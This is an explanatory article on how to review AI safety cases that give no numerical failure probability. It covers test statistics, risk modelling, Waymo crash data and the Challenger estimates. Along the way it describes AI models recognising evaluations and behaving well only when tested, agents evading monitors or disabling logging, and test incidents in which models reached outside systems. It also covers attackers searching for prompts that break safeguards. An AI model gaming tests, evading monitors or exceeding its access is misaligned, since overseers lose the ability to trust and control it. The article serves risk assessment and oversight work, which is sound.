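# Judging AI safety cases that give no failure probability

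## What a safety case is, and what is missing when it gives no failure probability

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. Operators of nuclear plants and offshore platforms write them, as do builders of aircraft and military equipment. Since about 2024, companies that train the most capable ("frontier") AI models have started to produce safety cases too, or something close to them. In the older industries, a safety case may give a failure probability, which is the chance of a defined harmful failure per use, per hour or per year. AI companies usually conclude with a phrase such as "very low risk" instead. A regulator or outside reviewer cannot compare that phrase with a numerical limit, so they have to judge the safety case by its argument and evidence.

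AI bodies have adopted the UK Ministry of Defence's definition of a safety case. The ministry's Defence Standard 00-56 defines it as "a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence". The argument must make "a compelling, comprehensible, and valid case" that the system is safe for a particular application in a particular environment. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) adopted this definition in 2024. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), by Buhl, Sett and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, uses a shorter version in which the system has to be "safe enough".

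A safety case consists of a claim, an argument and evidence. The claim is what the developer wants others to accept, for example that a model cannot help anyone carry out a new kind of cyberattack. The evidence is the material that supports the claim, such as scores on hacking tests. The argument connects the two by explaining why a model with the dangerous ability would have scored higher. Without that explanation, a low score could mean either that the model lacks the ability or that the testers failed to draw it out. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) found this gap in a published framework for AI safety cases, which goes straight from evidence to a claim of no risk from novel cyberattacks.

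Buhl and colleagues treat scope, the conditions under which the argument holds, as a further component. It covers who can use the model, which safeguards are running, and how much the model may improve before the case expires. In their sketch, the developer allows for one year of gains from better prompting and tools, plus a set amount of extra training, and must write a new case once the model exceeds that allowance. They also put the burden of proof on the developer, so a system counts as unsafe until someone has argued convincingly that it is safe.

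Feakins and colleagues date the first formal use of safety cases in the UK to the nuclear industry in 1965. Companies in energy, petrochemicals and transport had traditionally assured safety by following design rules. According to Buhl and colleagues, accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s cast doubt on this approach, because a company could follow the rules without examining the safety of its system as a whole. A safety case requires the company to argue that its system achieves a given outcome, using whatever methods suit that system.

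Critics have long argued that safety cases give false assurance because a good one is hard to write and review. Buhl and colleagues concede that there is little empirical evidence that the practice works, although most practitioners think it does. Safety engineers use the term "paper safety" for a case that has become a bureaucratic exercise in confirming what everyone had already decided. "Whitewashing" is a broader term for presenting a system as safe through a document whose conclusion did not depend on the evidence.

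### How large the risk is, and how sure anyone can be

Engineers define risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity, so a failure probability is part of an estimate of how large a risk is. Confidence is a separate matter, and means how strongly the evidence justifies believing a claim. A developer can have excellent evidence that a risk is large. A developer can also call a risk "very low" with hardly any evidence, and this may be an honest best guess and still a poor basis for a decision.

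In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) stated the size of the risk separately from their confidence, and a summary of their finding needs both. They were assessing misalignment, which means an AI system pursuing aims or taking actions that its developers and users would reject. They judged the risk "very low, but not completely negligible", and were "moderately confident" that the model, Claude Opus 4, had no consistent dangerous goals.

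A little arithmetic shows how much the lost half can matter. Suppose a developer argues that the yearly probability of some disaster is p. The argument is sound with probability c, and if it is unsound the true figure is q. The overall probability is then

P = c × p + (1 − c) × q

Suppose the developer's figure p is one in ten million, the chance c that the argument is right is 99%, and the chance q of failure if the argument is wrong is one in a thousand. The overall chance of failure, P, is then about one in 100,000. That is a hundred times the developer's figure, and almost all of it comes from the one-in-a-hundred chance that the argument is wrong. These values are invented, and in practice nobody may know q. But the same thing happens whenever a claimed risk is much smaller than the chance of a mistake in the reasoning, whether the developer states the claim as a number or in words.

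### One claim in three forms

Suppose a company wants to let an AI coding agent, a model that carries out programming tasks on its own, work on the company's servers. The security team fears that the agent might switch off the logging that records its actions. The company could state its safety claim in any of these forms.

| Form | The claim | What a reader can check |
|---|---|---|
| Qualitative | "The risk that the agent switches off logging is very low. It never did so in testing, its account has no permission to change the logging service, and a second program reviews its commands." | Whether each reason is true, and whether the reasons together are enough |
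| Semi-quantitative | "Likelihood: remote (band 2 of 5, under 1 in 10,000 tasks). Severity: major (band 4 of 5). Our risk table accepts this combination if monitoring is in place." | Where the bands begin and end, how this hazard ranks against others, and whether the table is older than the assessment |
| Quantitative | "The probability is below 1 in 10,000 per task, with 95% confidence. The agent did 30,000 test tasks, drawn at random from real work, and never switched off logging." | The sampling, the arithmetic, and whether the figure falls under a limit |

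Qualitative assurance is a safety claim supported by argument and evidence and expressed in words, without a failure probability. Semi-quantitative assurance sorts likelihood and severity into ranked bands, sometimes with numerical limits. Quantitative assurance includes a failure probability or an expected amount of harm, along with the developer's derivation of it. Without the derivation, a reader would learn no more from "1 in 10,000" than from "remote".

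The quantitative version lets the reader check the confidence level and estimate how often incidents would happen. If the agent switched off logging once in every 10,000 tasks on average, the chance of seeing 30,000 clean tasks in a row would be 0.9999 to the power of 30,000, or about 5%, which is where the 95% comes from. At 2,000 tasks a day, that rate would mean an average of one incident every five days. A security team might find that unacceptable even if it would have accepted a risk described only as "very low".

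But the quantitative version is incomplete too, because it leaves out the fact that the agent's account has no permission to change the logging service. That may be the best reason to expect no incidents, and the true rate could be far below the limit that the tests support. The qualitative version includes this reason, so a reader can challenge it. If the tests provide little evidence, the claim about permissions becomes a load-bearing claim, meaning that the case's conclusion would fail if the claim were false. A reviewer would then look for a defeater, which is a specific reason to doubt a claim, a piece of evidence or the step between them. For example, the agent might be able to read a file that contains an administrator's password.

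Numerical estimates have defeaters too. The calculation above assumes that the agent behaves in real use as it did in the test. Some models can recognise that they are being tested, which is called evaluation awareness, and their behaviour in the test may then be unrepresentative. If the coding agent recognised the test, its 30,000 clean tasks would be weak evidence of how it would handle the next 30,000 in real use, even though the arithmetic would still be correct.

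Engineers often make semi-quantitative claims. Feakins and colleagues describe safety integrity levels, which are ranked grades that engineers assign after a risk assessment to set how much a safeguard must reduce risk. They see a possible parallel in the graded levels of Anthropic and Google DeepMind, but those levels mainly rank what a model can do and which protections it then needs, and a model's level does not give a failure rate.

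### Safety cases, risk reports and system cards

AI companies publish several kinds of safety document, and only some of them contain an argument that a system is safe enough. To make that argument, a developer needs an acceptance criterion, which is the level of risk or the standard of argument that a system must meet before anyone may use it. A risk report is a developer's published assessment of the risk from its models and safeguards. It may contain a safety case, but it need not compare the risk with any criterion. Bowman and colleagues chose the title "risk report" because they were describing the risk as they saw it and did not want to imply that Anthropic had met a level fixed beforehand. When a report has no criterion, the developer cannot fail to meet one, and readers must judge the risk by their own standard.

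A system card is the document of test results that a developer publishes with a model. A safety case may use these results as evidence, but Buhl and colleagues say that neither a collection of relevant information nor a checklist of good practices amounts to a safety case. The developer still has to explain why the results are sufficient. Buhl and colleagues also distinguish safety cases from safety frameworks, the company-wide policies that set out which capabilities count as dangerous and what the company will do about them. Showing that a developer followed its framework is not enough for a safety case, which must also justify the framework by arguing that a system that passes the framework's tests is safe enough.

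### What AI bodies and companies ask for

The GovAI proposal of October 2024 contains a failure probability. Buhl and colleagues wanted developers to write a safety case before a major decision, an independent party to review it, and a board or regulator to base the decision on it. To show what a case might look like, they defined risk as unacceptable if the yearly probability of an event that kills at least 1,000 people is one in ten million or more. They offered the sketch as an illustration and did not claim that such a case would be adequate. The evidence they listed with this threshold was expert consultation, capability tests, reports from red teams (people who try to break the safeguards) and forecasts of how far the model might improve. None of these produces a yearly probability, let alone one that small.

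AISI's programme, set out in the same year under its earlier name, the AI Safety Institute, asks for no failure probability. The institute thought it was not yet possible to write full safety cases for models much more advanced than those of the day. It proposed "sketches" instead, which are detailed arguments about particular safety methods in which the writers guess at the results of experiments that nobody has yet run. It expected a mixture of evidence, from mathematical arguments to facts about how a company is organised, and it singled out the failure of a capable red team to break a safeguard. AISI counts such a failure as evidence only if there are grounds to think that the red team was skilled and had good reason to try hard.

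Feakins and colleagues, who work in the older tradition of safety engineering at the University of York, found that the vast majority of the literature that followed is qualitative. They accept this, since safety engineers also use qualitative argument, but they argue that too many AI safety cases start when the model is finished and treat it as safe because the developer could find nothing wrong with it. An aircraft is safe to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, and test flights are one part of the argument for its safety. The criticism applies especially to a safety case that gives no failure probability, because the history of design choices may be some of the best evidence available.

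Anthropic's policy at the time of the 2025 pilot committed the company to making an "affirmative case" once its models passed a certain capability threshold. The company would have to argue that it had reduced the risks from misaligned models "to acceptable levels", but the policy attached no probability to "acceptable". The pilot also gave its conclusion entirely in words. Anthropic now publishes risk reports periodically.

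OpenAI has moved towards safety cases more recently. The April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework* bars the release of a model with "High" capabilities until the associated risks are "sufficiently minimized", an acceptance criterion stated in words rather than numbers. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported in August that the company was rewriting its safety rules after an unreleased model had reached outside systems during an internal test. In September, OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward. This partly answers the complaint about timing. OpenAI called full safety cases an "aspirational north star"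 and acknowledged that new and complex behaviour at each level of capability makes it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, of 18 November 2026, applies the approach through to release. The company describes safety cases as evidence-based safety arguments and requires a review before a model moves from isolated research to use by staff, and another before it goes to the public. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a detailed Japanese summary, adds that OpenAI may stop training or withhold a model if the evidence falls short of its standard. The claims the safety case depends on most change between stages. During research, OpenAI relies mostly on isolation and monitoring because it does not yet trust a model's training alone to prevent harm. Once staff or customers have the model, safety depends more on the model's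 own behaviour and on filters that block dangerous requests.

The summary gives many numbers but mentions no failure probability among the conditions for moving a model to the next stage. OpenAI can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. When an agent in training reached an outside chatbot on 20 September, monitoring caught it within 15 minutes and a person began investigating three minutes later, but stopping the job took two and a half hours. These figures are useful, and a reviewer should want more of them. However, they measure how fast a safeguard responds after something has gone wrong, not how often things go wrong.

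People disagree about whether developers should give a failure probability. Without one, a safety case cannot be compared with a limit. If a regulator adopted the one-in-ten-million threshold from the GovAI sketch, nobody could tell whether "very low" met it, and two companies could use the same phrase for risks a thousand times apart. Others worry that a number without a basis misleads, because readers will compare it with limits, multiply it and repeat it as though someone had measured it. Feakins and colleagues expect many of the quantitative methods of safety engineering to work poorly for systems as uncertain as frontier AI. They also note that the severity of human extinction appears to be infinite, so even a negligible probability does not bring the calculated risk down to an ordinary size. Both objections can apply to the same safety case, and which should weigh more depends on whether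 the developer had evidence from which anyone could have derived a failure probability.

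## Deciding whether a failure probability can be supported

A developer can calculate a failure probability by counting failures in tests or in real use. If there are too few failures to count, the developer can model how the harm would happen and ask experts to estimate the figures that nobody has measured. A reviewer can check the limits of both methods, often with simple arithmetic, to find out whether a developer that wrote "very low" could have given a number.

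### What a run of clean tests supports

If a system fails with probability p each time someone uses it, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)^n. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) uses the complement, 1 − (1 − p)^n, which is the chance of at least one failure.

Now suppose that the testers see no failure. A large p would make that result surprising, and by convention statisticians reject any p that would produce a clean run less than 5% of the time. The largest p that survives satisfies

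(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = −2.996. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

This is the 95% upper bound for a clean run. The limit in the earlier coding agent example came from the same rule, where 30,000 clean tasks support a failure rate below 3 in 30,000, or 1 in 10,000.

Ten thousand clean trials support an upper bound of 3 in 10,000 on the failure rate. The true rate may be far lower, or zero, but the tests don't justify claiming that. If people then use the system a billion times, a rate of 3 in 10,000 would mean 300,000 failures. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) puts the traffic of deployed language models at billions of queries a day.

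The 95% describes how often the method works, so a system whose failure rate was exactly 3/n would still get through n trials cleanly one time in twenty. A reviewer who wants 99% confidence replaces the 3 with 4.6, and a single failure in the n trials raises the 95% bound to about 4.7/n. A clean record is also weak evidence about the distant future. After n clean trials, someone who began by thinking every value of p equally likely should put the chance of another n clean trials at only about one half.

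The bound also depends on how the testers worked. If they repeat each of 100 scenarios 100 times, and failure depends mostly on the scenario, they have closer to 100 trials than 10,000, and the bound is about 3%. If the people or programs grading the results miss half of the failures, the bound doubles. The trials also have to resemble real use. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) stress in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that the reliability of ordinary software depends on its environment. They knew of no way to test a program in one environment and predict its reliability in another.

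### Why testing cannot reach very small rates

The same rule implies that a claimed failure rate of p requires 3/p trials without a failure. A rate of 1 in 1,000 requires 3,000 trials, and a rate of 1 in 10 million requires 30 million.

Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA's Langley Research Center, calculated how long testers would have to wait for a flight computer to fail. The usual requirement was a failure probability between one in ten million and one in a billion for a flight of one to ten hours. A computer with one chance in a billion of failing on a ten-hour flight will fail, on average, once in 10 billion hours, or 1.14 million years. Testers running 10,000 copies at once would still wait 114 years on average for a failure, and Butler and Finelli thought cost would rarely allow more than ten copies.

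Engineers had hoped to avoid the wait by tracking how fast a program improved as they removed its bugs. In one experiment that Butler and Finelli re-analysed, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% to under 0.1% over the first six bugs. They extended that trend to the standard for flight computers and found that programmers would have to remove 23 bugs, and that finding the last one alone would take about 340,000 years of running the program.

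Littlewood and Strigini explain why progress slows so much. Programmers find and remove the faults that cause frequent failures first, and the remaining faults are hard to find because they rarely cause failures. In test data from a command and control system, the total testing time was 22 times the expected time to the next failure after 40 failures had occurred, and 70 times after 130. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running. Repairs are also risky, since a bad fix can make a program worse by any amount, and testing can rule that out only through another long run without failures.

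Redundancy can lower the estimated failure probability, but the estimate then depends on an assumption that is hard to confirm. If an AI agent attempts something harmful in 1 of 1,000 tasks, and a separate monitor misses 1 in 1,000 such attempts, multiplying gives one in a million. This is valid only if the monitor is no more likely to miss the agent's real attempts than the ones in its test. Butler and Finelli examined the equivalent assumption for flight software, that programs written by separate teams fail independently. They concluded that no practical experiment could confirm it at such low rates, and that the arguments for it were too weak to take it for granted. An agent and a monitor built from similar models could easily share a blind spot. Testing the two together avoids the assumption, but supporting a figure of one in a million then again takes 3 million trials without a failure.

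Littlewood and Strigini still thought numerical requirements could be sensible. The standard for civil aircraft was less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. For a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, that means about a 10% chance of at least one such failure, which is a reasonable requirement. They also thought it wrong to exempt software from numerical limits when the rest of a system has them. They concluded that a requirement can be sensible, and a system may even meet it, without anyone being able to show that it does. Adding evidence of good engineering practice to the test results helps, but they judged it insufficient.

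According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for software at the top safety integrity level, but elsewhere recognises that such testing can hardly ever demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

AI developers have one advantage over the makers of flight computers, because they can run many copies of a model at once. Butler and Finelli allowed an exception for systems that act rarely in use but run quickly in a test. A program that takes one input a day and processes it in a tenth of a second could be tested to the one-in-a-billion standard in about 16 months. A large AI company could run a million test conversations, which would support a bound of 3 in a million per conversation if they met the conditions above.

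The probability of a catastrophe is harder to estimate from repeated trials. Supporting the GovAI sketch's threshold of one in ten million a year by counting failures would require 30 million years of records without a catastrophe.

### Driverless cars, where failures are common enough to count

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, publishes enough data to support failure rates. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. They had 0.67 crashes with a reported injury per million miles, 82% fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers on comparable roads. Those roughly 180 crashes are enough to estimate the rate closely and to compare cities and types of crash. Crashes that killed or seriously injured someone were 95% lower, but that figure is based on only about three crashes, where human drivers would have had 58.

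Waymo lists no serious-injury crashes in Los Angeles or Atlanta and reports a 100% reduction in both cities, but the 3/n rule gives a different upper bound for each. In Los Angeles its cars had driven 67.1 million miles, so the bound is 0.045 crashes per million miles, less than a third of the human rate of 0.15. In Atlanta they had driven 8.6 million miles, so the bound is 0.35, which is above the human rate of 0.22. Average human drivers would have had about two such crashes over that distance, and would have had none about 15% of the time by luck. The Atlanta record is therefore consistent with cars that are no safer than human drivers.

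Waymo does its own analysis, but it starts from crash reports it must file with the federal road safety regulator, and it publishes the report numbers so that others can repeat the work. A journal article, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), applied the method to the first 56.7 million miles. The comparison still needs some estimates. People fail to report about 32% of injury crashes to the police, so Waymo raises the human injury rate, and it also adjusts for the parts of each city where its cars drive most. The company acknowledges that no perfect comparison exists, but an 82% reduction leaves considerable room for error in these adjustments.

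All of this evidence came after the cars were on the road. Waymo calls it "retrospective validation", and uses a separate safety case to judge whether its cars are ready to drive. The crash record became useful because crashes are frequent, have an agreed definition, and happen to human drivers at a known rate. Some AI failures are similar. For example, a company could count how often a coding agent deletes the wrong file and compare that with how often human programmers do.

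### Where the assumptions fail for advanced AI

The worst failures of advanced AI do not fit this pattern, and more trials may not help.

People keep changing what they use AI models for. A company may test a model as a coding assistant, and six months later customers have connected it to their email and bank accounts. Developers also change the model itself through further training, new instructions and new tools. Each change raises the problem that Littlewood and Strigini saw in repairs. The failure-free trials took place before the change, and how many of them still count is a matter of judgement.

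Attackers deliberately look for prompts that make a safeguard fail. If only one prompt in a billion does, random testing will almost certainly miss it, but an attacker who finds it can use it repeatedly. The attacker can also publish it, and other people may then cause thousands of failures in one afternoon. A failure rate per prompt is therefore of little use to a reviewer, who would learn more from how long skilled people took to break the safeguard.

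Evaluation awareness also weakens test results as evidence of how a model behaves in use, because the model may behave well only when it recognises a test. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) lists it among the reasons experts at a workshop distrusted test results as measures of risk. Suppose a model recognises nine tests in ten and always behaves well when it does. Then only 1,000 of 10,000 clean trials are informative, and the bound rises from 3 in 10,000 to 3 in 1,000. If the model recognises every test, the trials support no bound. Before using the 3/n rule for misalignment, a developer therefore has to show how often the model can tell a test from real use, which is difficult to measure.

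Finally, some of the harms have never happened. Jackson and colleagues point out that insurers can check a flood-risk model against records of floods, but there are no records of AI catastrophes, and near misses are poorly documented. The lack of a catastrophe so far is weak evidence of safety, because the systems that might cause one are new and become more capable every few months.

### Forecasting rare behaviour from small samples

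Jones and colleagues, a team mostly at Anthropic, found a way to learn more from a test with no failures. When a model refuses a dangerous request, the tester records a pass. But the model chooses its words partly at random, so if someone sent the same request repeatedly, it might eventually comply. The chance that it complies on any one attempt might be one in a hundred or one in a billion, and a single refusal looks the same in either case. Testers can estimate this chance, which Jones and colleagues call the elicitation probability, by sampling many answers or by reading the probabilities the model assigns to particular words.

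Their method is based on how the worst prompts get worse as the sample grows. Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one prompt in n exceeds. A result from the statistics of extreme events suggests that, for large n, −log Q(n) should shrink by a constant factor each time n grows tenfold. The researchers fit this pattern to the ten most dangerous prompts in a small test and extend it to larger numbers of prompts.

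Suppose that in a test of 1,000 prompts, the one-in-100 prompt has an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁶, or one in a million, and the one-in-1,000 prompt has a probability of 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third. If it shrinks by another third at each tenfold step, it will be about −2.7 for the one-in-10,000 prompt, a probability of 1 in 460, and about −1.8 for the one-in-100,000 prompt, or 1 in 60. Even if the model refused all 1,000 test prompts, the developer would have good reason to expect it to comply with some prompts after release.

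Jones and colleagues tried this on requests for instructions to make 10 dangerous chemicals and 9 biological substances. Another model wrote the prompts, and the models under test included Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3 Haiku. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true figure. In a wider set of trials, they used between 100 and 1,000 prompts to forecast the most dangerous prompt among 10,000 to 90,000. In those trials, 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten, and 34% were too low. The average error was 1.7 powers of ten, or about fiftyfold, so some forecasts must have been much further off. A simpler method they used for comparison did worse and was too low 72% of the time.

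This is a real improvement on the 3/n rule, which can't exclude 300 failures in 90,000 trials after 900 clean ones. The method also has a measured error, which is unusual for forecasting in AI safety. But it assumes that the test prompts and the real ones come from the same source, and the simulated attackers did not adapt to the model's answers. Jones and colleagues report success over at most three powers of ten, while going from 1,000 tests to a billion uses would take six. A safety case that relies on such a forecast should therefore state the forecast's range and use it only for prompts like those in the test.

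### Building a number from a model and expert judgement

If nobody can count the harm directly, an analyst can break it into the steps that lead to it, estimate each step, and combine the estimates. Nuclear engineers have worked this way since the 1970s. SaferAI, a non-profit organisation that studies risk management, has applied this method to cyberattacks by criminals who use AI. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) reports nine such models and presents one in enough detail for a reader to follow every step.

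In the scenario, a gang of about ten people rents ransomware, which is software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. The gang breaks into companies with 75 to 250 employees through unpatched software exposed to the internet, copies their data, encrypts their systems and demands a ransom.

**The baseline.** Murray and colleagues first estimated the yearly damage in a world where AI gives attackers no real help. They needed four figures.

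| Factor | Best estimate | Range (5% to 95%) | Where it came from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gangs making this kind of attack | 10 | 1 to 40 | About 700 ransomware affiliates, cut down by assumed shares for size of gang, choice of victim and method |
| Attacks per gang per year | 200 | 75 to 500 | Between an estimate from staff time (150) and one from past attacks (350) |
| Chance that an attack succeeds | 6.4% | given for each step | The chances of success at each step, multiplied together |
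| Cost per successful attack | about $0.8 million | $0.3 million to $1.5 million for recovery, $50,000 to $400,000 for ransom | Industry surveys |

Multiplying the four best estimates gives about $102 million a year. These estimates rely on a lot of judgement. To estimate the number of gangs, for example, Murray and colleagues assumed that about 200 of the 700 affiliates were gangs of the right size, that 40% of those attacked companies of the right size, that 40% of the remainder both stole and encrypted data, and that 29% of those got in through software flaws. That leaves nine or ten gangs. Industry reports support some of these shares but disagree with each other. Their estimates of how many ransomware attacks involve stolen data ranged from 30% to 96%.

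They also checked whether the result was plausible. It implied that each gang member earned about $210,000 a year before costs. If every other ransomware criminal earned about as much, total ransom payments would be around $600 million a year, not far from a published estimate of $813 million for 2024. Checks like these can catch a result that is wrong by a factor of 100, but they are unlikely to catch one that is wrong by a factor of two.

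**The change due to AI.** Murray and colleagues next estimated how each factor would change if the gang had unrestricted use of the best AI of October 2025. They described that AI by its results on two sets of hacking tasks, Cybench and BountyBench, and asked nine cybersecurity experts what an attacker could do with a model that solved tasks of a given difficulty. The experts gave estimates with ranges, discussed them, and revised them. Because this took so long, the team also had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, play five imaginary experts, and used its answers for all nine scenarios.

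The link from test score to crime is weak in places. Neither set of tasks covers ransom negotiation, so the team used Cybench for that step because it includes some cryptography. Several of the human experts said they found it hard to infer from the tasks whether a victim would pay.

The simulation drew a value for every factor from one expert's ranges, multiplied the values, and repeated this 100,000 times. With the simulated experts, the yearly damage from this one type of attack was between $8.8 million and $1.75 billion in the middle 90% of runs, with a most likely value of about $103 million. The top of that range is about 200 times the bottom. The most likely value is almost the same as the baseline, but the baseline came from a plain multiplication, not a simulation, so the match does not show that AI made no difference.

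The human experts expected AI to raise the damage much more than the simulated experts did, in some cases by over ten times as much. The two groups agreed closely about chances of success but disagreed about quantities, such as how many new gangs would take up this kind of crime. An earlier pilot, *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), asked 11 experts about a single factor, the chance that attackers succeed in creating and using malware. It concluded that the AI models of the time might raise that chance by 5 to 10%. Even a small change can matter when it affects several factors, because the risk model multiplies them.

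Some results were products of the method. In two of the nine scenarios, AI appeared to reduce the damage. Murray and colleagues traced this partly to the simulated experts' view that AI tools would get in the way of skilled attackers. It also happened partly because the simulated experts gave narrower ranges than the baseline. Cutting off a long tail of very bad outcomes lowers the average, even if nobody believes the risk has fallen.

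Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. They published the numbers to help experts find where they disagree, and the model works well for that. Someone who thinks $103 million is too low can dispute the number of gangs, give a reason and see how much the total changes, which they couldn't do if the estimate were only "moderate risk".

### What the modellers do not know

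Jackson and colleagues set out the open problems in September 2026, after a workshop with 22 experts. Murray is a co-author, so the criticism comes partly from people who build these models and want them to succeed.

They consider the most basic difficulty to be the lack of outcomes to check a model against. A model that has never been tested against real events cannot be shown to be accurate, and waiting for the events would defeat its purpose. They suggest partial checks instead. An analyst can vary each input to see whether the answer changes much, or test one part of the model for which data exist. A model that passes is less sensitive to mistakes in its inputs, but it could still be wrong about the world.

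The results may also be routinely too low, because analysts can model only some of the ways harm might happen and their total omits the rest. Many current estimates may therefore be lower bounds, according to the workshop. A lower bound can help a company decide which attack to defend against first, but a safety case needs an upper bound, which shows that the risk is no higher than some level.

Most models also treat their inputs as independent, which Jackson and colleagues think is rarely justified. An AI model that is good at writing malware is probably good at hiding it too, so if the estimate for one step is too low, the others are likely to be too low as well. Modelling these links takes a lot of work, because five inputs have 10 pairs that might be related and ten inputs have 45. A more detailed model requires more judgements about which inputs are related, and when data are scarce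 the extra detail can give "a false sense of accuracy".

Using language models as experts adds another problem, because they are the same kind of system as the ones being assessed. The baseline will also get harder to estimate, because there may soon be few attackers who work without AI.

The workshop did not conclude that analysts should stop modelling risk. Two models may give very different estimates of yearly damage and still be useful if both show that the same defence, out of three, would reduce it most. Jackson and colleagues also describe a method that sorts AI risks into bands and records the assumptions behind each one, which would count as semi-quantitative assurance. They see risk models as a source of evidence for safety cases.

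### False precision and the Space Shuttle

A figure has false precision when it is more exact than the evidence supports. "$102 million a year" sounds accurate to within 1%, although the simulation of the same attack covered a 200-fold range. Murray and colleagues give the range and a warning, but someone who copies the single figure into a summary may leave both out.

The physicist Richard Feynman sat on the commission that investigated the loss of the Space Shuttle Challenger in 1986. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the commission's report, he wrote that estimates of the chance of losing a Shuttle and its crew had ranged from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000. The working engineers gave the higher figures and management gave the very low ones. At 1 in 100,000, Feynman noted, NASA could launch a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

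Management could have found the problem before the accident by applying the 3/n rule. The Shuttle had flown 24 times without a loss, which supports an upper bound of about 1 in 8. So the flight record could not confirm even the engineers' figure, let alone one a thousand times lower. To support its figure, management would have needed 300,000 flights without a loss, or other strong evidence, such as tests of each part and a sound argument for combining them.

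Later flights fit a risk of 1 in 100 far better than one of 1 in 100,000. NASA lost a second Shuttle, Columbia, in 2003. *Side discussion*, an online note, quotes a New York Times article that put the record in 2005 at 2 losses in 113 flights, or 1 in 57. If the true risk had been 1 in 100, the probability of two or more losses in 113 flights would have been about 31%. If it had been 1 in 100,000, the probability would have been less than one in a million. With only two losses, the record still leaves a wide range for the true risk, from roughly 1 in 500 to 1 in 16.

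The Shuttle shows that stating a failure probability doesn't prevent wishful thinking. Managers would have been just as wrong if they had written "very low". But the number made their disagreement with the engineers visible, since both groups could have signed a statement that the risk was low. It also gave Feynman something to test. A reviewer who sees a very small probability in an AI safety case should ask how many trials without a failure it would take to support it, and how many the developer has. If the developer has far fewer, the case must also rely on an argument, and the chance that this argument is wrong may be much greater than the stated probability.

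### What an AI developer can measure today

*The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (Ashmore, 2014) argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, but probably not in all. It warns that where they can, merely following a standard may mean missing chances to reduce risk. Similarly, an AI safety case may be right to give no overall failure probability but still leave out figures that the developer could easily have collected. A reviewer can find these omissions by going through the claims one at a time.

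| Claim in the safety case | What the developer can measure | What the figure leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| The agent seldom makes a certain mistake in ordinary work | A failure rate, or the 3/n bound, from a random sample of real tasks | Other kinds of work and later versions of the model |
| A monitor catches a known kind of harmful action | The share of planted examples that it catches | Actions that nobody thought to plant, and agents that try to avoid the monitor |
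| Staff can stop a model quickly | Response times in drills and real incidents | Incidents that nobody notices |
| Safeguards hold against a known type of attack prompt | A success rate, and a forecast for perhaps 100 times as many prompts, with errors of tenfold or more | Attackers who adapt |
| The model lacks a dangerous skill | Scores on relevant tasks, with a record of how hard the testers tried | The chance that anyone comes to harm |
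| The model gives attackers little help | The difference in a controlled trial between people with the model and people without it | Attackers who are more skilled or more patient than the volunteers |
| The model has no hidden harmful aims | No failure rate at present | Almost everything, if the model can recognise tests |
| The yearly chance of a catastrophe is below a limit | No direct measurement, only modelled estimates with wide ranges | Any route to catastrophe that the modellers did not include |

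For the first six claims, a reviewer can reasonably ask for the figure, the number of trials and how the developer chose them. If the developer claims only that a monitor "reliably" catches harmful actions, it either did not test the monitor on planted examples or did not report the result. For the last two claims, a precise figure should worry a reviewer more than a missing one. The developer may have a good argument that the model has no harmful aims, but that argument will have to rest on how the developer trained the model, what researchers found inside it and what the model could do if the argument were wrong.

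## Reading risk words such as "very low"

A developer that cannot support a figure for its worst risks still has to describe them, usually with a phrase such as "very low". The phrase may refer to a probability, or to expected harm, which is the probability multiplied by the amount of harm. It may also refer to the harm the developer adds beyond what rivals' systems would already cause, or to a level on the developer's own risk scale.

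Suppose a company's models create a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of a catastrophe that kills 10 million people. Most of this risk comes from people who could cause the same harm with a rival's model, so closing the company would lower the yearly chance by only 1 in 100,000. The company could write "very low" and mean any of four things.

| What "very low" refers to | What lies behind it |
|---|---|
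| Probability | 1 in 10,000 a year |
| Expected harm | An average of 1,000 deaths a year, less than a thousandth of the number killed on the world's roads |
| Added harm | 1 in 100,000 a year, because most attackers would switch to a rival |
| Rank | The lowest of the company's five labels, with no figure attached |

A regulator might accept a 1 in 10,000 chance but refuse to license a product that kills an average of 1,000 people a year, although both can describe the same hazard. The phrase "very low" also leaves out the time period, which matters because a risk of 1 in 10,000 a year becomes about 1 in 1,000 over a decade.

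### What people understand by probability words

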